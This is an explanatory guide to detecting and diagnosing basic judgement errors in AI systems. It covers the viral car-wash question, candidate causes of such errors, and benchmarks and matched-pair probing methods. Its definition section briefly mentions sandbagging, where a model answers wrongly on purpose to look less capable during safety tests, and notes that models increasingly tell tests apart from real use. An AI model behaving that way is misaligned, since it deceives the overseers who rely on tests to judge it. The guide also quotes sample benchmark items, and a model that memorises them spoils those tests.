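# Basic judgement errors in AI systems: how to detect them and trace their causes

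## What a basic judgement error is and what could cause one

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts. The same systems sometimes fail questions that most people find easy. The best-known recent example spread across social media in February 2026: "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away ..." Other versions put the car wash 100 metres or 100 feet away.

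The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. In the post that *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats as the original, all four chat assistants recommended walking. Wunderlich put the question once to each model in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, a test for the software company Opper, and 42 chose walking. Their reasons hardly varied and would hold for an ordinary errand: 50 metres is a short distance, walking saves fuel, and it is better for the environment.

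A basic judgement error is a wrong answer or action on a matter that most people get right without special knowledge. The definition includes actions because many AI systems now buy things, edit files and send messages with little supervision. Because it also depends on what most people get right, a tester needs a human baseline (people's score on the same questions under stated conditions) before calling a question easy.

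A basic judgement error is different from not knowing an obscure fact, such as who founded a village football club, or failing an olympiad geometry problem, since most people would fail at these too. It also differs from deliberate misbehaviour, in which the system could have given the right answer but gave a wrong one to serve some aim, such as looking less capable during a safety test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise treats unreliability (fabricated information, faulty code, misleading advice) separately from loss of human control. Errors and deliberate misbehaviour are harder to tell apart in practice, because models now more often distinguish tests from real use, according to the same report. But it is hard to see what aim a system would serve by recommending that someone walk to the car wash.

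The viral wording of the car wash question states the purpose of the trip in its first sentence. Some people who defended the models online still blamed the question, and IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes one of them calling it a "stupid and unclear example". Their objection would be fair if the question left out the purpose, because it would then have no single right answer. In a poll by Opper, for example, one model replied that walking would be sensible for checking prices or making a booking.

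A failure mode is a recurring pattern of errors that share a mechanism, and it matters more to a tester than a single wrong answer. Errors on the car-wash question seem to belong to one. Li and colleagues describe other cases with the same structure, such as a nearby pharmacy that cannot fill the prescription and a cheap copy shop that cannot certify a document. In each case, an attractive feature of one option makes it easy to miss that the option will not work.

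### How a language model is made

Most of the evidence about these errors comes from language models, the systems behind chat assistants. A language model is a neural network, in effect a very long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again, building the answer one token at a time.

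Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text (or images, for an image model). At each position, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually comes next. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. This is close to 0 when *p* is near 1, and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. The program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. The penalty doesn't measure whether a piece of advice would work. It falls when the model gives high probability to whatever usually follows, and what usually follows a remark about somewhere 50 metres away is probably closer to "walk" than to "drive".

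Post-training follows pretraining and shapes the model's behaviour with examples, ratings or rewards. Developers may train the model on a chosen set of good answers. They may also have people rate its outputs and then train it to produce more of the kind that rated better, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. For mathematics and code, they can let a program check each answer and reward the correct ones. Writing a program to check whether a plan would get the car washed is much harder than writing one to check a sum.

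A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so a user who points out a mistake changes only the text of that conversation. Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist at IBM, explains in the company's article that a lasting correction takes another training cycle, which developers cannot run for every mistake.

Models also differ in whether they write out intermediate steps before answering. Those that do are called reasoning systems, and the steps are called a chain of thought. Each step becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. The model without written reasoning answered "a sugar cube" and made up a justification for every line. The reasoning model considered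 a pencil, a candle and coffee beans, and correctly chose the coffee bean.

Chris Hay, also of IBM, says in the same article that the models failing the car-wash question are typically small or have this "thinking" switched off. Those two conditions cannot explain every failure, because DeepSeek R1, a model built to reason in writing, was right only 57.8% of the time on questions of the same type that Li and colleagues wrote.

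### Why a high average can hide the error

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, of which 20 resemble the car-wash question. A model could fail all 20, answer everything else correctly and score 98%. Another model could get the same score by making 20 unrelated mistakes, but the first will fail nearly every time a user asks that kind of question. The mix of questions also changes after release. For example, an assistant for a chain of garages will often be asked about cars that need to be somewhere.

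Real models make similar errors. Li and colleagues gave 14 models 142 everyday questions, ten times each, in which an unstated condition rules out the tempting option. The average score was 84.2%. On questions where an object has to be at the destination, as with the car wash, the average was 61.5%, and Llama 4 Scout scored 29.4%. Averages for the other four kinds of condition ranged from 81.7% to 93.3%. Another language model graded the answers and agreed with human annotators about nine times in ten, so small differences mean little, but grading errors are less likely to explain a gap of 20 points or more.

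The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls such uneven ability "jagged". It also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on pre-release tests do not reliably predict how a system performs in real use. The reasons it gives include contamination (the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data) and tests that cover a narrow set of tasks.

### The candidate causes

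A wrong answer of this kind could come about in at least six ways.

- The material the model needed is absent from its training data, or too rare there for the model to learn it. This is a data gap.
- The data contain the error. Enough people have written down the wrong thing, and the model reproduces it.
- The model learned a shortcut: a surface cue that usually gives the right answer in training and misleads when conditions change.
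- The form of the input hides what the model needs. A model that receives words as tokens does not see their letters one by one, for example, which makes some spelling questions harder for it than they look.
- Training rewarded the wrong behaviour. If raters prefer agreeable or confident answers, post-training makes such answers more common whether or not they are right.
- The knowledge is there and the model does not apply it. It gives the relevant fact when someone asks for it directly, and then gives practical advice that ignores the fact.

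"Knowledge" in the last item means only that the model can produce or use the fact under some conditions, whether or not it understands or experiences anything.

Most of these causes can be made to fit the car-wash answer. Punto Informatico's *Chatbot in crisi*, an Italian news article, suggests a gap in the training data, because nobody writes articles about something as obvious as how to get a car to the car wash. Hay similarly suggests that models can make this mistake if they have not seen this kind of question before. Both explanations are plausible, but neither comes with a test. In one of the answers Wunderlich collected, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, and then recommended walking. This is evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, in which the training data lacked the fact that cars go into car washes.

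*BrainBench* (2026), a set of 100 brainteasers for language models, argues for the shortcut explanation. It says that models have learned from millions of examples that nearby places are for walking to. It also says that the models know a car must be present at a car wash but fail to activate that knowledge. It therefore gives two of the six causes for the same answer, and it infers both from which categories of question had low scores. Models that had never learned the fact would have much the same low scores.

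Better evidence for unapplied knowledge comes from changing the prompt, the text a model receives. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the 100-metre version twenty times under each of several conditions. The model was never right when it received only the question. It was right 85% of the time when instructions made it set out the situation and the task before answering, but only 30% of the time when the prompt supplied facts about the user's car and where it was parked. The study covers one model and a small number of trials, but it is evidence against Wunderlich's conclusion that the correct answer "isn't accessible" to models that scored zero in ten attempts, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5.

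Two larger studies reach a similar view. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports that models that had gone along with an impossible task could often supply the relevant common sense once the misleading task was removed. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) base the claim in their title, *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, on measurements inside two models, but the intervention that should have corrected the answer worked in only one.

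There is less evidence for the other causes in this case. Raters may well like advice that saves fuel and provides a little exercise, and *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a research survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), lists human-feedback training among the things that amplify biases in models, but it is a guess that it did so here. The form of the input looks like the weakest candidate, since the purpose of the trip is stated plainly, although Song and colleagues do note that the design of these networks makes them sensitive to the order in which information arrives. Errors in the data also seem a less likely cause, since advice to walk short distances is usually good, but text from after February 2026 includes many copies of the wrong answer along with explanations of why it is wrong.

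Several of these causes can be true at once, because they describe different stages of the same process. Suppose the training text has a data gap: it contains many short trips on foot but very few in which the purpose of the trip overrules the distance. The model then does well in training by relying on distance, which is a shortcut. It may have learned from other text that a car must be at the car wash to be washed, but that knowledge goes unapplied because it has too little influence on the answer. A developer who stopped at "data gap" and added more pages about car washes might change nothing, because the training text was short of examples in which purpose overrules distance.

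Detecting an error and explaining it are separate steps. To detect an error, a tester has to show that the wrong answer recurs and that people given the same question get it right. To explain it, the tester changes the wording, the prompt or the training data and sees which change affects the answer. Correct answers need checking too, since a model can answer "drive" just because it tends to choose the cautious option. *The Model Says Walk* checks for this by pairing each question with a version in which the hidden condition no longer applies.

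A model may also answer correctly because it has memorised the viral question. Danilevsky says the example no longer works because models have learned it from Reddit. She seems to be at most partly right, because 22 of the 35 models in a later poll, Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, still chose walking, while 12 chose driving.

### The order of work

Testers looking for these errors before a company releases a system first choose which ones to look for, since nobody can test every everyday situation. They then write targeted probes, small tests that each aim to reveal one suspected error. Because probes find only what their writers thought of, people or programs next search more widely by building an adversarial test set, a collection of items written, filtered or searched for because the model fails them. Song and colleagues describe research in this area as moving in the same direction,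 from simple tests that expose a failure to larger evaluations that show how general it is.

The tester then confirms that the error is real by repeating the questions, comparing the results with a human baseline and checking for contamination. Diagnosis comes next, so that the tester doesn't waste effort explaining a fluke. It comes before repair because the six causes need different repairs. Missing examples require new data, for instance, while fixing a misplaced reward means changing the post-training. Finally, the tester retests the model with questions it hasn't seen, since a model trained on the old ones may pass because it has memorized them.

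## Deciding which errors to test for

A tester starts from a description of who is meant to use the system, what they will give it, and what it can do in response. For example, a chain of garages might put an assistant on its website. Customers would type questions and upload photographs of warning lights, and the assistant could give advice and book or cancel appointments.

For each of those tasks, the tester asks what normally makes the obvious answer right and what could make it wrong. A customer who asks which branch to use normally wants the nearest one. But that branch is the wrong answer if it is shut that day, if it can't service the customer's electric car, or if the car needs towing and the tow truck will only go to another branch. Each of these circumstances suggests a suspected error to test for, such as "recommends the nearest branch although it cannot do the job". "Lacks common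 sense" is too vague to go on the list, because no particular answer would confirm it.

The list soon has more errors than there is time to test, so the tester ranks them by how often the situation will come up and how much harm a wrong answer would do. Sending a customer to the wrong branch wastes an afternoon, but telling a customer with failing brakes to drive there could kill them, so that error belongs near the top even if few customers ask about this.

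### CheckList

CheckList is a method for drawing up such a list systematically. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrowing from software engineering the practice of testing what a program does without looking at how it works inside. The tester draws a grid. Its rows are capabilities that the system needs, such as vocabulary, negation, handling names and keeping events in order. Its columns are three types of test:

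- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple items with known answers, all aimed at one capability.
- An invariance test changes a detail that should not matter and checks that the answer stays the same.
- A directional expectation test changes something that should matter and checks that the answer moves the right way.

One cell of the grid combines negation with minimum functionality. For a system that labels customer comments as positive or negative, Ribeiro and colleagues filled this cell with a template consisting of "I" followed by a negation, a positive verb and a thing. It produces sentences such as "I didn't love the flight", for which the right label is always negative. One commercial service got 76.4% of these sentences wrong.

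The garage assistant needs different rows. One could be "notices when the customer has to bring the car". In a minimum functionality test, the customer would ask how to get to a tyre change two streets away. For an invariance test, the tester could change the make of the car, which should not affect the advice. For a directional test, the tester could replace the tyre change with paying a bill, which should shift the advice towards walking.

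To measure whether the method helps, Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people with experience in language processing two hours to test a model that judged whether two Quora questions meant the same thing. Participants without help wrote 5.8 tests on average and found 2.2 bugs, counting only those they rated at least 3 out of 5 for severity. Those given the list of capabilities wrote 10.2 tests and found 5.5 bugs. A third group, given the list and templates for generating sentences, averaged 13.5 tests and 6.2 bugs.

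Most of the gain therefore came from the list of capabilities. The templates let people write far more examples per test but helped them find, on average, less than one more bug each. With 18 participants the exact figures are rough, but the increase from 2.2 to 5.5 bugs is large enough to take seriously.

The method is harder to apply to a chat assistant than to the models of 2020. Those models chose one of two or three labels, so a program could check the answer. An assistant writes paragraphs and takes actions, and the list of capabilities it needs is open-ended. Testers also have to think of the grid's rows themselves. A tester who never thinks of "notices when the car has to come along" will fill in every cell and still miss the car-wash error.

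### Lists of known failures

Published collections of failures are one place to look for missing rows. Song and colleagues sort the failures in the research literature by the kind of reasoning involved and by the kind of failure. The reasoning can be informal (everyday intuition and social judgement), formal (logic, mathematics and code) or embodied (predicting and acting in the physical world). The failure can be fundamental, a limitation or a robustness issue. Fundamental failures come from how the models are built and affect many tasks. Limitations show up in one field where people expect competence. Robustness issues are results that look adequate but change when someone slightly changes the question.

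Several of the survey's entries translate directly into suspected errors for the garage. One is "proactive interference", in which earlier information disrupts a model's use of later updates, much more than it does in people. A test for this could have a customer move an appointment from Tuesday to Thursday and then to Friday. Another is weak inhibitory control, in which a model sticks to a familiar pattern after the context has changed. The car-wash answer looks like a case of this. Under social reasoning, the survey covers failures to track what another person believes. For instance, the assistant might assume that a customer knows about a recall notice that only the garage has seen.

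The second axis is less useful at this stage. Calling a failure "fundamental" is a claim about its cause, which the tester doesn't yet know. The columns also overlap, because fundamental failures often show up as robustness problems too, according to the survey. It is safer to classify a suspected error by what the system does wrong and leave the cause open. Many of the studies in the survey tested models as old as GPT-4, so an entry is a reason to run a test, but a current model may pass it.

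*BrainBench* is closer to a ready-made list of basic judgement errors. Its 100 questions fall into 20 categories of five, and each category has a tempting answer and an explanation of why it is wrong. Tang, its author, drew the categories from earlier tests, collections of failures online and exploratory testing. Eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI answered the questions without further instructions, and another language model marked the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking (written reasoning before the answer) scored highest, at 80.3%. GPT-5.4 scored 70.7%, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini each scored 39.7%.

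The categories differ much more than the overall scores suggest:

| Category | The mistake | Average of eight models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit physical constraint | Recommends walking although the car or boat has to be there | 40.0% | 73% |
| Wrong vantage point | Suggests looking from a place where the thing is out of sight | 40.0% | 67% |
| Default assumption | Fills in an unstated detail with a stereotype | 51.7% | 87% |
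| Social intent | Takes a request or sarcasm literally | 56.7% | 80% |
| Broken device | Recommends searching online when the internet is down | 60.8% | 80% |
| Goal and means | Endorses an action that goes with the goal but does not achieve it | 78.3% | 100% |
| Growth | Underestimates exponential growth | 95.0% | 100% |

The averages make current models look worse than they are, because they include the two GPT-4o models, which got every question in the first category wrong. Without those two, the average in that category would be about 53%, which is still low for questions as simple as whether a boat has to be at the dock for repairs.

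These results are useful only as leads. *BrainBench* describes ten runs per question in its text, but its results table counts 300 answers per model, which is three runs. If there were three runs, each model's score in a category rests on 15 answers, and one answer changes it by 6.7 points. This weakens the prominent claim in *BrainBench* that extended thinking harms some kinds of judgement. Thinking raised the overall score by about three points in both models that had the option. The largest drop in any category, 26.7 points for GPT-5.4 on simple physics, is a difference of four answers.

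There is no human baseline either. Every model got the same three questions wrong every time. They may be excellent questions, or they may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key, and only people's answers could show which. The average score fell only from 66.6% to 64.0% when the questions were translated into Chinese, so the errors don't depend on some quirk of English wording. But the changes for individual models ranged from a fall of 8.3 points to a rise of 6.0, so a garage with Chinese-speaking customers would have to test in both languages.

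Lists of text questions miss the errors a system makes when judging images and video. *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026), a Russian press report, describes a test by Scale Labs and the start-up Elorian with 288 still scenes and 234 video clips. Its questions include whether a car will fit through a gap between parked cars, and who in a room holds the unspoken authority. People scored 93.1%. The best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%, and the median model scored 30.9%. If customers upload photographs, the garage therefore has reason to add visual errors to its list of suspected errors.

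### What incident records add

Incident records include situations that earlier testers left out, sometimes with fatal results. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated and published *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

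According to the Board, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and each time the label changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she was going. The Board also found that the design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. By the time the system predicted a collision, it was too late to avoid it.

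Drivers know that people cross roads outside crosswalks, so failing to account for this is a basic judgement error, even though in this case the engineers had left the possibility out of the design. One invariance test in a grid like CheckList's could have caught the error by moving the pedestrian from the crosswalk to the middle of the block and checking that the car still brakes. But to write that test, someone would have had to think that the crosswalk might affect the software's response.

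The Board found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. A tester can take the failed assumption from such a report, here "people cross at crosswalks", and add it to the list for any system that shares it, which might well include a delivery robot. Few of the garage assistant's errors would ever lead to an official investigation, but complaints and cancelled bookings can also reveal failed assumptions. Such records still over-represent errors that somebody noticed, and a customer who follows bad advice to the wrong branch may never report it.

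### Whether easy tasks can be left out

Easy items are worth keeping on the list because an AI system that does well on hard tasks can still fail easy ones. People who can do calculus can nearly always add, so an employer who has seen an applicant do calculus doesn't need to test addition. But a model that has passed a professional exam still has to be tested on simple questions, such as those about car washes.

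Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in *Nature*. They compared older and newer models from three families (GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM) on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and rearranging information, with items ranging from very easy to very hard for people. The models did better on items that people found easier, but even the largest models with the most post-training made errors at every level of difficulty. Those models also declined fewer questions than earlier ones and gave more answers that were plausible but wrong. People checking the answers often missed the mistakes.

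All of those models are now several generations old. Nobody seems to have repeated the whole design on models from 2025 or 2026, but two newer studies test parts of it.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests only problems that are simple to explain, easy to solve and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. Its 544 prompts, some with images, come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on single attempts, far better than any model from 2024. When a model had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and variants, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. For the weakest of the 18, the share of problems it could sometimes solve was 80 points higher than the share it solved every time. Part of the fall is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time gets four independent answers in a row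 right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). But even if a model fails only a few per cent of the time, a garage with thousands of customers will run into those failures every day.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which fits the results from Scale Labs. Because every prompt is easy, the exam can't show whether a model makes fewer errors as questions get easier, which Zhou and colleagues also measured.

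*When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) tested 30 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on quiz questions about everyday and popular culture at three levels of difficulty. People's scores fell gradually as the questions got harder, but on topics where a model was weak, its scores were about equally low at every level. The comparison with people was only a pilot, the models had at most 70 billion weights, and a quiz tests facts more than judgement. Even so, the result is a reason to test easy items from every topic the system will handle, including those where it has already passed a hard item.

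The assumption therefore looks more reliable than it did in 2024 for the strongest models working with text, but still not reliable enough to justify leaving out the easy items. A tester can reasonably spend less time on easy, low-stakes text questions, but should still include easy questions about images and easy questions where a mistake could hurt someone.

### How quickly a list goes out of date

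Test makers write sets of easy questions around the failures of particular models, which newer models soon replace. The *Technical Performance* chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI report finds that leading models now take only months to master tests that were supposed to stay hard for years.

SimpleBench tests everyday judgement with 213 questions about space, time and social situations, along with trick questions, each with six options. An early version of its website, *Simple Bench*, claimed that people could score over 90% while leading models got less than half right. The human average was later reported as 83.7%, but that came from nine people, too few for a firm baseline. OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first 13 models tested, scored 41.7%. GPT-4o scored 17.8%, barely more than the 16.7% expected from guessing, and GPT-4o mini scored 10.7%. GPT-4o mini's below-chance score suggests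 that the wrong options misled it, as they are meant to in a good trick question.

By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had reached 76.4% on SimpleBench. Claude Fable took the lead in June 2026 with 81.9%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 79.6%, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko. *SimpleBench* (2026), a page by the browser company Tabbit, gives the newest figures, which are 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 86.5% for GPT-6 Astra Pro in early September. Both would be above the human average. These figures continue the trend, but Tabbit marks them as unverified, so they need confirming.

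Two things limit what a tester can conclude from this. Even at 86.6%, a model gets about 29 of the 213 questions wrong on an average run, and the total doesn't show which ones. The standard prompt also helps the models with instructions that a garage's customers won't write. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, it tells most of them that they are experts at reasoning who always pick the most realistic answer, and asks them to think step by step.

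The change was even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to work out during play. People can solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, François Chollet, one of the researchers behind it, said that the top models scored below 1% (Semafor, *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*). The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the test, later put the best score at release at 0.50% in a revision of its paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In July, the foundation's page *Claude Opus 5* listed that model's score as 30.16%.

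In September, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9%. On the same day, the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that the model scored 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness, which it treats as the like-for-like figure, and 99.9% on a harness with features that OpenAI designed. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls, among other things, how much of the earlier play remains available to the model. On the like-for-like measure, the best score rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in about six months. The other 37 points came from changing the harness.

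That difference matters when testing a product, because customers use the model together with its surrounding software, or harness. A suspected error that disappears in one harness can return in another, so the tester should test for the listed errors in the version customers will get.

The makers of these collections are trying to keep them current. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that leading models improved significantly on the exam over six months, and invites the public to submit everyday questions that models still get wrong. A tester can do the same on a smaller scale by recording, for each suspected error, which model last made it, in which harness and on what date. An error that no recent model has made can move down the list, unless its potential harm is serious enough to keep it near the top.

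## Writing targeted probes in matched pairs

A program that answered "drive" to every question would pass the car-wash test, but it would also tell people to drive 50 metres for a coffee. A correct answer to the car-wash question is therefore weak evidence that a model accounted for where the car has to be.

A second question can separate the two. Li and colleagues, whose everyday questions produced the 61.5% average described earlier, suggest asking whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card. Buying a gift card doesn't require the car, so the sensible answer is to walk. Unlike a model with a fixed leaning, one that takes account of the purpose of the trip should change its answer.

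The questions form a matched pair, which is two test items that differ in one respect. The right answer should change if the difference matters and stay the same if it doesn't, as in CheckList's directional and invariance tests.

Fixed leanings appear in real tests. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) asked models whether any solution could satisfy a set of logical rules, and found that a model could score deceptively well by saying "yes" too often. It addressed this by requiring the model to produce the solution, which a program could then check. In *Geometric Parrots* (2026), a test of spatial and physical reasoning about images, several models scored about as well as a program that always gives the same answer.

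The same doubt applies to results from single questions about the car wash. The instructions that helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the study by Jo may have led the model to take account of the car, or they may just have made it more likely to say "drive". *BrainBench* also scores each brainteaser on its own.

### Pairs in which the answer should change

Researchers were building such tests before chat assistants existed. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied models that decide whether one sentence implies another. They suspected that the models answered "yes" whenever the first sentence contained all the words of the second. This shortcut gives the right answer for "The judge was paid by the actor", which implies "The actor paid the judge". It gives the wrong answer for "The actor was paid by the judge", which contains the same words but does not imply that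 the actor paid the judge.

Their test set, HANS, covers three versions of this shortcut. A model might assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words, any run of adjacent words within it, or any complete clause within it. With the last version, the model would infer "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran". For each version, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates in which the shortcut gives the right answer and five in which it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 examples from each template, 30,000 in total, so HANS matches groups of examples rather than individual ones.

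One of the models was BERT, a leading language model at the time, trained on a large collection of inference examples called MNLI. BERT got 84% of MNLI's own test right. On HANS, it scored between 95% and 99% on items where the shortcut works. On items where the shortcut misleads, it scored 16% for loose words, 4% for adjacent words and 16% for clauses, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A tester who had used only items where the shortcut works would have thought BERT almost perfect.

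McCoy and colleagues gave HANS to online workers and discarded the 105 who failed simple control questions. The remaining 95 scored 76%, so that figure is a baseline for attentive people. Three linguists scored 97%. The workers found HANS harder than ordinary inference questions, but they did about equally well whether the right answer was "yes" (75%) or "no" (77%), while BERT's errors were almost all on questions where the right answer was "no".

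A likely reason is that MNLI's training examples included 2,158 that fitted the loose-words shortcut and only 261 that contradicted it. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples like those in HANS and trained BERT again, it scored 100% in all six groups. They then repeated the training with some sentence types left out. BERT did well on some of the missing types but got 0% on passive sentences whose right answer was "yes". It had probably learned a new shortcut, answering "no" to passive sentences, because those still in the training data had that answer.

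BERT had already done well in another researcher's test of matching verbs to their subjects. McCoy and colleagues therefore thought that it had probably learned the necessary grammar in earlier training, but didn't apply it because MNLI had too few training examples that required it.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) presents a procedure for improving existing tests with this kind of pairing. An expert takes an item from a test and makes small edits, most of which change the right answer. For example, if a question asks which of two battles came first, the expert might swap the dates. The edited versions of one item form a contrast set.

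The researchers did this for ten datasets and tested a strong model on each. Accuracy at labelling film reviews as positive or negative fell from 93.8% to 84.2%. On DROP, which asks questions about numbers and events in a paragraph, the score fell from 79.9 to 54.2. The researchers also tested one another on four of the datasets, and their scores fell by between 0.4 and 6.8 points, so harder wording explains little of the drop.

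Gardner and colleagues also measured contrast consistency, which is how often a model got every item in a set right, including the original. For sentences about pairs of images, the model got 76.4% of the originals and 61.1% of the edited items right, but completed only 30.1% of the sets. Much of that gap arises because completing a set requires several correct answers. These sets have about three items each, so independent answers at those rates would complete roughly 29% of them (0.764 × 0.611²).

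The model's consistency was only 17.3% on a grammar test of which word a phrase attaches to. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase starting with "with" attaches to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it attaches to "demanded". The model nearly always chose the same word whatever the phrase contained, much like a model that always answers "drive".

For most datasets, each edit took one to three minutes, so 1,000 edits took between 17 and 50 hours. Failing a set shows that the model makes mistakes on items like that one, but passing doesn't show that it is right about all similar items, because nobody can write every possible edit. The scores are out of date, since the models tested were far weaker than today's.

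### Pairs in which the answer should stay the same

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested whether changes that shouldn't matter cause models to make mistakes. They took 100 word problems from GSM8K, a popular test of school arithmetic, and turned each into a template with blanks for the names and numbers. They then filled in each template in 50 ways, which gave 5,000 problems. New numbers change the answer but not the steps that lead to it, so a model that can follow the steps should do about equally well on every version.

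The 25 models' scores varied between sets of problems. Gemma2-9B, for example, scored over 12 points higher on its best set of 100 problems than on its worst. Changing the numbers affected scores more than changing the names. Twenty-one of the models also scored higher on the original problems than they typically did on the variants. One explanation the researchers offer is contamination.

Accuracy fell further on GSM-NoOp, a variant that adds a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Every model tested did worse on such problems, and Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell by more than 65%. Showing a model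 eight worked versions of the same problem without the extra clause usually didn't help.

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesise that the models cannot reason logically and instead imitate steps from their training data. The kiwi answers fit just as well with the narrower explanation that the models have learned to use every number in a problem. This shortcut normally works because nearly every number in a school problem is needed.

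Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, dispute the evidence from the changed names and numbers. A model that struggles with one problem will tend to fail most of its fifty versions, so the versions are not independent tests, and a difference in scores can depend on which 100 problems the researchers happened to choose. Długosz and colleagues reran 20 of the open-weight models with an analysis that allows for this, and only 8 showed a statistically significant change. They also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to match them. The larger numbers accounted for half of these changes.

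This is a serious objection to the general claim about reasoning. But a test with 100 original problems can miss a modest drop, so it doesn't show that the other 12 models were unaffected. The objection also doesn't apply to the kiwi result, because Długosz and colleagues did not examine the added clauses.

Nobody seems to have published GSM-NoOp scores for the leading models of 2026, but newer studies have tested other irrelevant details. When Li and colleagues added harmless clauses to everyday questions, such as a remark about the colour of a couch's cover, the accuracy of ten recent models changed by at most 2.3 percentage points. When *Geometric Parrots* added visual grain to its images, Claude Opus 5 had the largest drop, 6.1 points, while Gemini 3.8 Flash lost only 0.1.

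Neither detail is as tempting as the five small kiwis, which look like something to subtract. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), which tests models that use software tools, found that models that reasoned in writing coped worse with noisy information than other models in most settings. They often invented explanations that made the noise seem to belong. Recent models therefore seem fairly robust to plain irrelevant details, but testers still need pairs in which the added detail looks useful.

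### The distance sweep

In the car-wash question, a short distance favours walking, but a hidden constraint (the unstated condition that the car must be at the car wash) rules it out. Wu and colleagues call the influence of the stated distance "salience bias". Li and colleagues varied only the distance to see how it combines with the constraint.

They used seven open-weight models, because these let a researcher read the exact probability of each possible next word. After the question they added "Final:" and compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive":

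*s* = log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive)

A positive score favours walking and a negative one favours driving. They calculated the score at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, then did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far.

If the constraint controlled the decision, the car-wash score would be below zero at every distance. Its curve would also be flat, because the car has to be there however near or far the car wash is. The curves in all seven models instead fell as the distance grew. They had much the same shape as the coffee-shop curves but lay lower:

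*s*(car wash, *d*) ≈ *s*(coffee, *d*) + δ

Here *d* is the distance and δ, a roughly constant negative number, is the constraint's push towards driving. The effects of distance and the constraint trade off against each other, so over a short distance the push towards walking can be stronger.

Qwen3-32B, for example, scored 8.4 for a coffee shop 10 metres away, which means odds of about 4,400 to 1 in favour of walking. For a car wash at the same distance it scored 4.9, or about 130 to 1. The constraint had a large effect, but nowhere near enough to change the answer. The model didn't favour driving until the car wash was 2 kilometres away, and the other five models that failed the original question switched to driving at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

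GPT-OSS-120B was the only model that favoured driving in all six wordings of the car-wash question. Its curve also fell with distance. It got the answer right because it barely favoured walking even for coffee 10 metres away (0.9), so an average shift of −2.5 was enough to make it favour driving. Someone who had asked only the car-wash question would have concluded that it handled the constraint differently from the other models.

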